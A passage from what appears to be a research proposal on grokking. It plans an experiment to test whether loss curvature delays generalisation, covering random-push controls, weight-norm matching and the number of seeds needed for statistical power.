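One group of copies would be pushed towards lower curvature and another towards higher curvature. A third would be given random pushes of the same length, perpendicular to the same vectors. Unlike the random subspaces, this control would disturb the weights as much as the real intervention. If curvature delays generalisation, the flatter copies should generalise sooner than the randomly pushed ones, and the sharper copies later. If the eigenvalue changes several-fold but the timing of generalisation doesn't, sharpness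 is probably a by-product on that task.

The norms should follow the reference run instead of staying constant, because *Omnigrok* showed that holding the weights at a small fixed size almost removes the delay. Truong and colleagues partly addressed this by including a condition with controlled weight norm when they intervened on representation entropy. Without such controls, even a large effect can be hard to interpret. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) describes a method that keeps hidden activations close to a sphere and speeds up grokking as much as 6.3-fold, but its developers could not tell which of several correlated changes caused the speed-up.

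Three seeds would be too few. In Xu's three unrestricted addition runs, the time to generalise had a mean of 3,358 steps and a standard deviation of about 310. Detecting a 10% change with 80% probability would take about 14 seeds per group. Truong and colleagues used ten seeds, and their effect of 0.70 standard deviations only just reached significance. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 32 seeds per group, though starting every group from the same initial weights could reduce the number.

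The largest eigenvalue also shouldn't be the only measure of success. Even with every layer's norm fixed, a push could lower it by rebalancing weights within a layer or by making the network more confident on some examples and less on others. Measuring relative flatness and the spread of confidence across training examples would help detect this.
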